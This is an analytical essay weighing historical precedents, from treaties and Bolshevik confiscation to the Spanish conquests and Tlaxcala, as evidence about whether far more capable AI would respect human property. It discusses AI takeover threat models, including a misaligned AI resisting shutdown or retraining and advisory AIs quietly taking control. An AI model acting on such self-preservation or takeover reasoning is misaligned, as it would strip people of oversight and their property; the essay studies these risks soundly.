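# What human history can and cannot tell us about living with far more capable AI

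## The question, and how an argument from precedent works

The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and many researchers expect development to continue well past that point. If it does, people will live alongside systems that can plan, build and understand far more than humans can. Would such systems keep the agreements they made with people? Would they let people keep their homes, savings and shares?

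Nobody has lived with AI far more capable than people, so those who want evidence about it tend to turn to history, which has many cases of a strong party dealing with a weak one. States have signed treaties with nations that later grew too weak to enforce them. Governments have seized land and factories. But rich countries also contain millions of retired people who no longer work, own a good deal, and have little fear that anyone will take it. A *precedent* is a historical case that someone uses as evidence about how a similar situation will turn out, and these precedents support different conclusions. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, opens with Viking raids and feudal lords who took tribute from their serfs, remarks that conventional wisdom expects a superintelligent machine to behave no better, and then argues that it might well stop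 short of taking everything.

For now the question is about the future, because people still own AI systems and make the laws that govern their use. But these systems are becoming more capable. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. For mostly software tasks, that length has been rising fast for several years. AI systems also prove long-open mathematical conjectures and write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

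### Two families of cases

The historical cases fall into two families, according to whether the two sides lived under the same law.

One family of precedents covers dealings between separate societies, through treaties and conquest. Examples are the United States and the Cherokee, the British in India, and the European settlers in Tasmania. The other family covers dealings inside a single society, such as those between workers and retired people, between a majority and a minority, or between everyone else and a *rentier*, someone who lives on income from property rather than work. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach and is safe from Amazon, even though Amazon has better lawyers, better software and vastly more money.

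The two families have very different records. Assadi observes that where a more sophisticated group gained by *expropriation* (taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment), the two sides had often met in war and shared no legal system. So it matters a good deal which family AI will belong to, and at present it partly fits both. AI systems work inside human companies, on machines that people own, but they have no legal standing of their own and cannot hold property, sign a contract or sue.

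Assadi guesses that expropriation becomes more likely if a sharply separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and less likely if many different kinds of AI grow up gradually inside organisations that also employ people. Assadi's wording makes plain that this is a guess from a handful of cases, but it suggests that which family of precedents applies depends partly on how people bring AI into their institutions.

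The border between the families is also not fixed, so a group can lose its place in the safer one. The Cherokee made treaties with the federal government as a separate people, and the same government later removed them from their land. A majority can also change the law so that it no longer covers some group, whose members must then deal with their neighbours roughly as a foreign nation would.

### From a known case to a new one

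An argument from precedent is a kind of argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of such arguments: two cases are alike in certain known ways, the first has some further feature, and so the second probably has it too. Good and bad arguments both fit this form. Philosophers have never found an acceptable rule for telling them apart, and counting the similarities certainly doesn't work.

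Three cases from English and Scottish law illustrate how an argument from precedent works. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs had brought down a lift. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects, so the reason for the original decision did not apply.

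The argument therefore depends on why the outcome occurred. The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia entry sets out, proposes two tests. In the known case, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the outcome. There must also be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case. An argument from history therefore has three parts: a known case, the mechanism that produced its outcome, and the claim that the same mechanism is present in the new case. Most disputes about AI and history concern the second and third parts. For example, everyone agrees that retired people keep their savings, but retired people also vote, have children who love them, and belong to a group that most workers expect to join. If those facts explain their security, the example offers little comfort about AI, but it may offer quite a lot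 if the explanation is that everybody relies on the same law of property.

Some features shared by a precedent and a new case count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, but the similar cold on Mars is not a reason to expect life there, because cold hinders life. Mars is more likely to have had life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, even though it resembled Antarctica less then. The same reasoning applies to treaties. If a treaty lasted for decades under a large *power asymmetry*, a relation in which one side could take what the other has and withstand the consequences, something other than the asymmetry must have sustained it. In a new case that lacks this other factor, sharing the asymmetry makes a treaty less likely to last.

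The philosopher Mary Hesse went further than Bartha and required the connection in the known case to be causal. That is probably too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He noted that points attract the fluid and predicted that they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve similarities to this thirteenth one. But he could propose an experiment to test the prediction. Nobody can run a low-stakes trial of life under far more capable AI and start again if it goes badly, which is a reason to hold arguments from precedent about such AI to something closer to Hesse's standard.

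There is also some reason to be wary of the first precedent that comes to mind. Psychologists in the 1980s concluded that people tend to recall past cases by their surface features and often miss ones that share a deeper structure. Later researchers disputed these findings, as *Analogy* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes.

### Promises, reputation and repeated dealings

Nearly all the cases, in both families, involve a *commitment problem*, which is the inability to make a promise believable because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. A state may sincerely intend to respect a border, but its neighbour may still doubt the promise, knowing that in twenty years the state will be able to move the border easily. The problem is worst for a *weakening partner*, a party to an agreement whose power or usefulness to the other side is falling.

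With AI, both sides face this problem. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, since a system that shares 40 percent of the owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. The AI, expecting this, has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly. People might promise to leave it running, but they cannot make the AI believe that they will still honour the promise once its abilities have grown. A treaty in which each side swore not to destroy the other would not work either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue over the breach.

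Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a gentler version. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap, and each would most like to have both. Whatever Rose does, Bill does better by keeping his cap, and the same goes for Rose. So both keep their caps, although both would have been happier with the swap.

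If Bill and Rose expect to deal with each other again, each must consider how the other could respond later to what they do now. Other people may be watching as well. *Reputation* is what others expect of a party based on its past conduct, so a breach can hurt that party in later dealings. Assadi's example is the removal of the Cherokee under President Andrew Jackson, which breached earlier policy and treaties. Other tribes then found American offers much harder to take seriously, which Assadi says worsened a series of expensive wars. The Cherokee themselves could do little to punish the breach, but it hurt the United States through *third parties*, people outside the agreement who could see what had happened and respond to it.

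A short calculation shows when the prospect of future dealings is enough to sustain cooperation. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of two construction firms that bid for one city contract after another. Each can cooperate by keeping its price high or cheat by undercutting the other. In each round, a firm earns T = 5 if it alone cheats, R = 3 if both cooperate, and P = 1 once cooperation has broken down. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with the present one. This weight can represent patience or the chance that there will be a next round.

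Suppose each firm cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. A firm that always cooperates earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A firm that cheats at once earns T and then P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation can last if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the firms' numbers this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A firm that cheats gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. If d is 0.5, those later losses are worth exactly 2 today, the same as the gain. If d is 0.25, they are worth only about 0.67, so the firm gains overall by cheating. If d is 0.75, they are worth 6, so it loses overall.

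When d meets the condition, cooperation can last, but it won't necessarily. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled laboratory experiments from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people played games of this sort for money. By the seventh game, when players had some experience, 49 percent opened by cooperating where d met the condition, compared with 14 percent where it did not. The difference is large, but about half of the players still cheated from the start in games where cooperation could have lasted.

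Part of the explanation is that the condition leaves out S, the payoff to a party that cooperates while the other side cheats. Dal Bó and Fréchette also use a stricter test, under which cooperating must be the better choice for someone who thinks the other side is as likely as not to cheat from the start. The required weight on the future is then (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). If S is 0, as it is for the construction firms, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If S is −20, because misplaced trust would be ruinous, it rises to 0.92. People who feared that a far more capable AI might take everything from them would be in something like the second position, and might reasonably refuse a bargain that both sides could in principle have kept.

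Salib and Goldstein's preferred remedy follows the same reasoning. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations already can, so that people and AIs could make many small trades. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and the value of future trades gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Thompson derives a condition of the same form for a superintelligence that no human government could punish. The superintelligence can seize everything at once or take a bearable share every year, and if it is patient, it takes the share. So even when the condition holds and people are safe from total expropriation, they can still lose a good deal of what they produce.

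### Where AI differs from the historical cases

The calculation for the construction firms assumes that the two parties are similar in strength, that the payoffs stay the same from round to round, and that a cheated partner can retaliate. Few of the historical cases meet all three assumptions, and AI may meet even fewer of them.

Four differences matter most. The *capability gap*, the difference between two parties in what they can do, plan, build and understand, could become far larger than any between human societies, and T, R and P would all shift as it widened. AI systems also share no biology with people, and it is unclear how much culture they share, so a precedent that depended on sympathy or kinship may not apply. Change may come so fast that the slow penalties that restrained states and rulers would arrive too late to matter. Finally, there may be no third parties able to punish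 a broken promise. The tribes that watched the Cherokee removal could still fight or refuse to sign treaties, but if a single AI system, or a closely coordinated group of them, were more powerful than everyone else combined, no onlooker would have that power.

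## The view that history is reassuring: law protects people who are no longer useful

In most countries, a large enough group of citizens could take whatever a smaller group owns, but this rarely happens. People who find history reassuring think the reasons for this would still hold in a society with far more capable AI. They argue that even AIs with quite alien goals would leave human property alone, because taking it would put their own property at risk.

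### Hanson's argument from law

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined that people learn to copy a human brain into a computer, creating a mind he called an upload, before they learn to design an AI. Uploads could run faster than a brain and copy themselves, so they would soon do much of the work, and wages would fall. Ordinary people who had invested early enough, for instance in firms that lend uploads money to make copies, could stop working and still get richer. But this would work only if the uploads repaid the loans, and Hanson asked what would stop them from taking over by force.

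He answered by asking what stops short people from killing all the tall people tonight. Short people know that blond people might be next, and that nobody can say where the killing would end. They also have tall friends. A footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a 2009 blog post, gives the reasoning in more detail, using retired people as the example. Working people could seize everything that retirees own, and Hanson gives several reasons why they don't. A seizure takes effort to organise, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Organising one seizure also makes the next easier, so everyone who takes part has more reason to fear becoming a later victim. Victims who live among the plotters are hard to single out. They hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other targets, and many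 people who deal with them would suffer from their loss. Workers also have more personal reasons to support the old, which may not apply to AIs.

A simple calculation shows how much fear of later seizures it takes to prevent the first. Suppose the victims own a share s of all wealth, and the others divide it in proportion to what they already have. Someone who had w before now has w/(1 − s). But suppose the seizure also creates a chance p that this person will later lose everything in the same way. On average, taking part pays only if

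(1 − p) × w/(1 − s) > w, which simplifies to p < s.

If the victims own 1 percent of all wealth, any added risk above 1 percent makes seizing it a bad deal. If they own half, the risk has to exceed 50 percent. So this fear protects a group with little wealth much better than a group with a lot. Humans own nearly everything today, so they would be a tempting target at first, though AIs might still need their help. If AIs later came to own most wealth, they would have less to gain from taking the rest.

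Hanson concedes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. Neighbouring nations have gone to war, ethnic minorities have risen against governments run by other groups, and slaves have rebelled. He therefore advises letting uploads live and work among ordinary people and use the same institutions for loans and sales. He thinks it might be especially unwise to tax them heavily, banish them to space or treat them as property. In the 2009 post, he similarly sees no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people to exterminate retirees, as long as the robots stay well integrated, gain power gradually and respect the law at every step. Companies now own their AI systems, which is one of the arrangements he warns against.

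AIs would also have practical reasons to stay within human institutions at first. A group of AIs that set up a separate economy would have to build factories and power stations, while its competitors could rent existing ones from people.

### Property as a focal point

Assadi makes a similar argument about property. A *focal point* is an outcome or dividing line that parties settle on because each expects the others to. Drivers, for example, may not care which side of the road they use, but each wants to use the same side as the others. Assadi thinks that secure property works similarly. AIs that trade and invest would need some rule about who controls what, and human society would already have one. If the AIs took everything from humans, every other owner would have to wonder whether the rule still held. The rule would therefore protect even humans who lived entirely off what they owned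 and had no work to offer.

Assadi doubts that this rule comes from human instinct, because hunter-gatherers have little private property. A skilled hunter who refuses to share meat faces ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. Sharing suits these groups because hunting depends heavily on luck. Large societies protect property because they find it useful, he argues, and AIs could do the same without human instincts. But the example also gives some reason to doubt that AIs would, since hunter-gatherers settled on a different rule that suited their way of life, and AIs might too.

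His main illustration is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily defeat them in a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that total expropriation, which leaves the victims with nothing, would destroy trust in property everywhere. A restaurant owner who expects to lose the business tomorrow might not bother to clean the floors. The gain would also be small, about $3,000 each if Alaska's property were split equally among the roughly 340 million other Americans. Someone who owned $300,000 would lose on average if the seizure added more than one percentage point to their chance of losing it all.

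But Alaskans are safe for many reasons, and nobody has tested which one matters most. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that Alaskans own a lot of guns and could do a lot of damage in a war. He added that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, while AIs far cleverer than people would not be in a similar position to us. Assadi said he meant Alaska as a hypothetical, not as evidence. His main evidence that expropriation is ruinous comes from Russia.

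### What happened in Russia

Between 1918 and 1921, under what became known as War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took food from peasants and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two-thirds, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. He called it perhaps the greatest economic catastrophe in Russian history.

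But Russia had just fought a world war and was now fighting a civil war, so these figures alone do not show how much harm the confiscations did. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, by the economic historians Markevich and Harrison (2011), estimates annual output for the territory that became the Soviet Union. The table gives these estimates as percentages of the 1913 level.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1927/28 |
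|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 118 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 73 | 49 | 44 | 49 | 100 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 111 |
| National income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 | 110 |

Assadi's 80 percent is about right for large-scale industry, whose output fell by 78 percent between 1917 and 1921. Small workshops did better, so industry as a whole lost about two-thirds of its output. Farm output fell by 44 percent, close to his figure for grain. But the choice of starting year matters, because the Bolsheviks took power late in 1917, and national income that year was already almost a fifth below its 1913 level.

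The timing suggests that confiscation caused much of the damage. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting of the civil war. The decline was also concentrated in the sectors the government was nationalising, and small workshops lost little that year. Markevich and Harrison conclude that confiscation and rule by decree disrupted the economy more than the fighting did. In a separate summary of the research, Harrison adds that the Bolsheviks intensified these policies in 1920 as the war was ending. Peasants had no reason to grow more than they needed if the state would take the rest, and in 1921 there was a catastrophic famine.

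This evidence has weaknesses. The records for 1918 are the worst of the period, and about a fifth of that year's fall in national income came from the army shrinking, because the estimates count military services as output. 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Economies (Russian Empire)* (2014), an encyclopedia entry, says output was probably about as low in the areas the Bolsheviks didn't control as in those they did. If so, Bolshevik confiscation can't be the whole explanation. But historians have done little research on the other areas, where armies also requisitioned food and land policies alienated the peasants. The entry puts output in 1920 at no more than 25 to 30 percent of the 1913 level, well below Markevich and Harrison's estimate, which gives some idea of how uncertain all the figures are.

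Assadi is probably right that confiscation on this scale did great harm, but his figures include damage from two wars. The recovery fits his argument less well. In March 1921 Lenin introduced the New Economic Policy, which let peasants sell their surplus and allowed private trade and small private businesses. The state kept heavy industry, the banks and the railways. National income passed its 1913 level in 1926/27, although income per head was still about 3 percent below its 1913 level a year later. The economy regained most of what it had lost once peasants and small traders could keep more of what they produced, even though the state did not return the big factories to their former owners. People living on shares in an AI economy would have more in common with those owners than with the peasants.

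### Trade with humans, or property without trade

Assadi's proposal resembles Salib and Goldstein's. He would give AIs the right to earn wages and to own anything a person can own, including land and shares. These rights would go to AIs whose goals stay fairly constant from one situation to another, which he thought was not yet true of the models available in early 2026. People could own land and companies, including chipmakers, but not the AIs themselves.

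The two proposals give different reasons to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein point to the value of future trade. They reject a simple right not to be shut down, partly because it would help AIs only at people's expense, whereas a contract can benefit both sides. For instance, people might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. They suggest that trade may also be why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war, and why countries that respect the economic rights of minorities tend to have less internal conflict.

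But this works only while people have something to offer. At first, they may still be better than AIs at some valuable tasks. Later they may have only a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less than an AI would by doing a particular task. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or one repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five designs in exchange for a repair, both come out ahead.

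Comparative advantage does not guarantee that a person can earn enough to live on. If a machine can do a repair for less than it costs to feed and house a person, no employer will pay that person a living wage to do it. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee peace, since an AI might gain more by taking a person's land than by buying their labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that useful trade could last much longer than many people expect. If it ended, their main reason to expect peace would no longer apply.

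In Assadi's account, AIs leave people alone because they want their own property to stay secure, whether or not they want human labour. He notes that Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, while he expects AI rights to improve those goals. If AIs could demand wages, a company would recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to share their earnings, so it would have more reason to train AIs that wanted to share them. In the AXRP interview, Filan replied that a company able to train such an AI could presumably train it to do anything else the company wanted, and property rights would then add little to human safety. Assadi answered that later generations of AI might drift away from the goals of the first, and that property rights would matter most then.

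Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* makes a broader historical case for markets and democracy. Marx expected industrial capitalism to push wages down, concentrate power and then lead to a crisis. Today wages are far higher than in his time and political power is more widely shared, partly because democracies built welfare states whose details nobody could have predicted. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democracy to cope with advanced AI too, although they may need radical changes. For example, elections might break down if AI voters could easily copy themselves. But employers still needed workers throughout the period when wages rose, so this history supports the argument from trade more than the claim that people would be safe with nothing to sell.

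### Owners who produce nothing

In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that property rights help people coordinate and give owners a reason to work and invest. Filan's main objection was that if humans produce nothing by 2100, AIs could protect the property of everyone who does useful work and take it from everyone who does not. Working AIs would still have a reason to work, since they would not expect to lose their own property.

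Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today may not be useful later. He imagined three kinds of AI, A, B and C, with A the least capable. All three do useful work when humans no longer can. Eventually better models make the A AIs obsolete, and they have to live on their savings, just as the humans do. If the others have already established that the useless lose their property, the A AIs will lose theirs. The A AIs can foresee this, so they have a reason to oppose the rule from the start. Assadi compared the rule to the saying that those who do not work shall not eat, which would also hurt workers once they retire.

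The reply depends on AIs expecting to become obsolete, but upgrades might keep them useful. Assadi suggested that people might get upgrades too. Filan thought this would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, while nobody designed the human brain. Filan also asked about AIs so advanced that nothing could ever replace them. Assadi answered that weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. This would restrain the strongest AIs only if they still needed the weaker ones.

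Another problem with Assadi's reply is that it assumes AIs would choose whom to protect by usefulness. Any AI might one day become useless, so each would have reason to oppose such a rule. But AIs could instead protect every AI and no human, and an obsolete AI would have nothing to fear from that rule.

Assadi recognises this possibility, but answers that most divisions between groups do not lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideologies or from threats carried out to remain credible. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans much more prominent. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the death of all the French. If AIs owned property, they would share some interests with human owners. That might make them less likely to unite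 against people, but it would not give an AI any reason to fear a rule that applied only to humans.

### When Assadi expects the argument to fail

Assadi describes two other situations in which AIs might abandon the existing system of property. In one, a single AI becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else. With no trading partners to alarm, it would have no reason to leave human property alone. In the other, AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights to avoid fighting over resources.

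He thinks perfect coordination is unlikely. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal when each has information that it can't safely reveal, or when they can't credibly commit to keeping the deal. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them could secretly build a weakness into it.

The danger from a single AI depends mainly on the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff could come from a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without waiting for new chips. This requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double software efficiency. Assadi thought there was about a 50 percent chance that recent AI research had met this condition. But recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which could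 not expand quickly enough during an explosion. In January 2026 he therefore put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent, though he called the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

Assadi finds history reassuring, but he still sees a substantial chance of catastrophe. In the AXRP interview, he put the chance of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. These figures are personal judgements that he did not derive from the historical cases. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. He expects wars and some seizures of property even in the better case.

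Filan also worried that, although fear of a chain reaction may discourage the first seizure, others have less reason to hold back once it has happened. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but said that other AIs might police the offender to protect the system they all relied on. He added that the United States should likewise have policed the white settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

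## The view that history is a warning: conquest and the decline of old elites

People who read history as a warning point to conquests in which a few hundred outsiders took control of an empire. These suggest that humans could lose nearly everything to AI within a few years. They also point to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before industrialisation and in many countries lost its dominance peacefully. Its decline suggests that humans could gradually lose control even if they kept their property.

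### Three small expeditions

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) bases his argument on three early sixteenth-century campaigns. He is not a historian and first relied on Wikipedia, but he later read three long histories and stood by his conclusions.

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés gathered allies who resented Aztec rule, met the emperor, took him hostage and gave orders through him. The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés. He defeated it and enlisted the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, but in 1521 Cortés returned with a huge army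 of allies and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed his attendants and took him hostage. The Spaniards later killed the emperor and ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who eventually rebelled. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Spain had complete control by 1572.

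Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Europeans. He helped the king of Portugal plan to seize ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could shut others out of the trade there. According to Kokotajlo, he had carried out the plan by 1513. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Better weapons helped in all three campaigns, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered the country if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known it far better than he did. He guesses that the Europeans also had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow. The Europeans had a good sense of which promises they could safely break, while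 their opponents often misjudged them.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might be able to take over without godlike technology, using only the kind of advantage in strategy and diplomacy that these commanders had. The conflict might be between groups of people rather than between people and machines. One group could follow the advice of AI systems, defeat its rivals and then find that the advisers were in charge. He also thinks an AI could take over during a slow takeoff, in a world full of AIs that people mostly control, if it were somewhat better than the rest.

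The conquerors also won while fighting each other. Pizarro's side fell into civil war in the middle of the conquest. This counts against the hope that AIs would protect people by keeping each other in check. But the conquistadors were fighting over the spoils, and none of them owned property that depended on Aztec or Inca law. Assadi's proposal would give AIs that kind of stake in human law.

### Who took Tenochtitlan

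For the final siege, Kokotajlo puts Cortés's forces at about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, or roughly 80 to 200 allies for every Spaniard. He puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

The ranges are wide because the evidence is poor. The historian Charles Gibson warns in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that numbers from this period are always difficult. He gives no total for the siege, though he thinks many soldiers from Tlaxcala, the most famous of Cortés's allies, probably fought in it. A figure like 200,000 is unreliable, but the allies clearly outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. The historian Andrea Martínez Baracs (1993) calls the conquest a war of Indians, led by Spaniards, against other Indians.

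Kokotajlo reasonably counts the alliances as part of the conquistadors' skill, but they change what the precedent can support. A thousand Spaniards defeated an empire of millions by leading one part of Mexico against another, and they ended up ruling both. The closest parallel with AI would be a system that many people willingly supported against their rivals and later could not remove.

### Disease, disorder and a small sample

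Critics objected that the conquerors owed much of their success to European diseases. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege, and the Incas were already suffering an epidemic when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this objection and limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading more history.

His best reply is that Albuquerque succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. Smallpox also killed many people on Cortés's side. Even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Aztecs, the survivors would have outnumbered the original 500 Spaniards by hundreds to one. But an epidemic on that scale also kills commanders and leaves fields unharvested, so a state's strength could fall much further than its population.

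Albuquerque's case is also weaker than the other two because he took ports and left the great inland states alone. He too relied on local allies and quarrels. His case is good evidence that a small force can seize valuable positions without an epidemic, but not that it can conquer an empire without one. Even if Kokotajlo had kept the limit he withdrew, his argument might have been almost as worrying, because a period of very fast AI progress could be chaotic too.

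He could also be accused of choosing cases that suited him, although one of them came from a real, if small, test. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from around the same time, and then found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. But the three men came from neighbouring kingdoms in the same period, and at least one probably copied another, so they are closer to one case than to three.

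In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with a large technical lead, but its leaders could see what had happened elsewhere in Asia. Japan modernised its army and economy and kept its independence. This fits Kokotajlo's view that experience matters and suggests that a weaker side can sometimes save itself if it has time to learn.

### What Tlaxcala kept

The strong should be most likely to keep their promises to allies who helped them win. Kokotajlo says that the Spanish betrayed their native allies and broke their treaties. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that Tlaxcala, one of those allies, kept some of its lands and that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. Historians of Tlaxcala partly support both accounts.

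Tlaxcala was an independent state that had held out against the Aztecs. Its army fought Cortés in 1519 and joined him only after losing. Tlaxcala sheltered the Spaniards after they fled Tenochtitlan, fought in the siege of the city and later helped conquer Guatemala. Martínez Baracs writes that the Tlaxcalans regarded themselves as conquerors alongside the Spanish and never as a conquered people.

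They used this record to ask for rewards. Their council commissioned a great painted history of the conquest, and in 1562 it sent a delegation to Spain. Gibson says that almost every privilege they received began as a petition. He also says that they seem not to have told King Philip II about the battles of 1519.

Many of these privileges were worth little. The most important was an exemption from tribute, but Gibson found that the Tlaxcalans paid tribute year after year from 1521. Another was meant to excuse them from compulsory work outside their province, yet they still had to help build the cathedral in Puebla. Other privileges were purely honorary, or officials ignored them.

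Some allies fared far worse. In 1530 and 1531 Nuño de Guzmán led an expedition to the northwest and enslaved the Tlaxcalans who had come as his allies. His interpreter reported that of 1,200 men from Tlaxcala, no more than twenty survived, nearly all of them in chains. Tlaxcalan veterans who settled in Central America also won an exemption from tribute in 1539, but by 1543 the friar Bartolomé de las Casas was complaining to the king on their behalf. Martínez Baracs says officials did not respect their privileges either.

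Tlaxcala did keep its own government. Lockhart (1992), in *Complex Municipalities*, describes how its council worked after a reorganisation in 1545. The four kingdoms that made up Tlaxcala each had a hereditary ruler and an equal number of council seats. The governorship rotated among the kingdoms, and the city's treasure chest held four separate funds.

The council could sometimes refuse the Spanish. In 1560 the viceroy asked for a thousand married men to settle along the dangerous road to the silver mines. The council agreed at first, but after considering who would take over the settlers' land and how their children would survive the journey, it asked to be excused. The viceroy had already said that the settlers must be volunteers, and he sent people from another group instead.

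Gibson regards the years around 1550 as the council's strongest. Tlaxcala still had a large Indian population, and most Spaniards in the region lived in Puebla. By the end of the century epidemics had greatly reduced the Indian population, and many more Spaniards and people of mixed descent had arrived. Officials granted them land in Tlaxcala despite royal orders, and their cattle damaged the Indians' crops. The royal tribute had also risen. When the council could not pay it, its officers went to prison and the government stopped working for months.

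The council survived this crisis, and Lockhart says it held together into the seventeenth century and beyond. Bustamante López explains in *Los propios y bienes de comunidad en la provincia de Tlaxcala* that the Crown set out in the late eighteenth century to control towns' finances and reduce their privileges. But Bustamante, in *Antiguo Régimen, privilegios y modernidad política*, describes an Indian council still taking part in a political conflict between 1815 and 1820, about three centuries after the alliance and shortly before Spanish rule ended. Tlaxcala is now a Mexican state, and Rendón Garcini notes in *Breve historia de Tlaxcala* that its borders closely resemble the old ones.

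Kokotajlo is right that the Spanish broke important promises, and Assadi is right that they did not take everything. The Tlaxcalans' survival is more comforting than the timing of their losses. They did best while they were numerous and few Spaniards lived nearby, and they lost ground as they became a weaker partner, even though the royal orders meant to protect them remained in place.

### Why conquerors leave things standing

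Many towns without Tlaxcala's privileges also survived, so Spanish gratitude may not explain Tlaxcala's survival. Lockhart says that local Indian states persisted throughout central Mexico, often until the end of the colonial period. The Spanish built their own system on top of these states, typically assigning the tribute and labour of each one to a Spaniard and later turning it into a parish and a town. Lockhart adds that other Indian towns resented Tlaxcala because it seemed to get all the credit for doing what everyone else had done.

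Assadi similarly explains that the Aztec royal family was kept because people were used to obeying them, which made Mexico easier to run. He tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Assadi also mentions the royal family of Hyderabad in India, who kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948.

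He uses these cases to argue that conquest rarely leads to total expropriation. That seems broadly right about human history, despite exceptions such as the near-complete destruction of the Tasmanians. But why conquerors held back matters more than how often they did. The Mongols wanted taxes, and the Spanish wanted tribute, labour and local rulers who could deliver both. An AI that wanted the same things from people would have a similar reason to leave them in place. If it wanted only land and energy, and had machines to do the work, these cases would give much less reason for hope.

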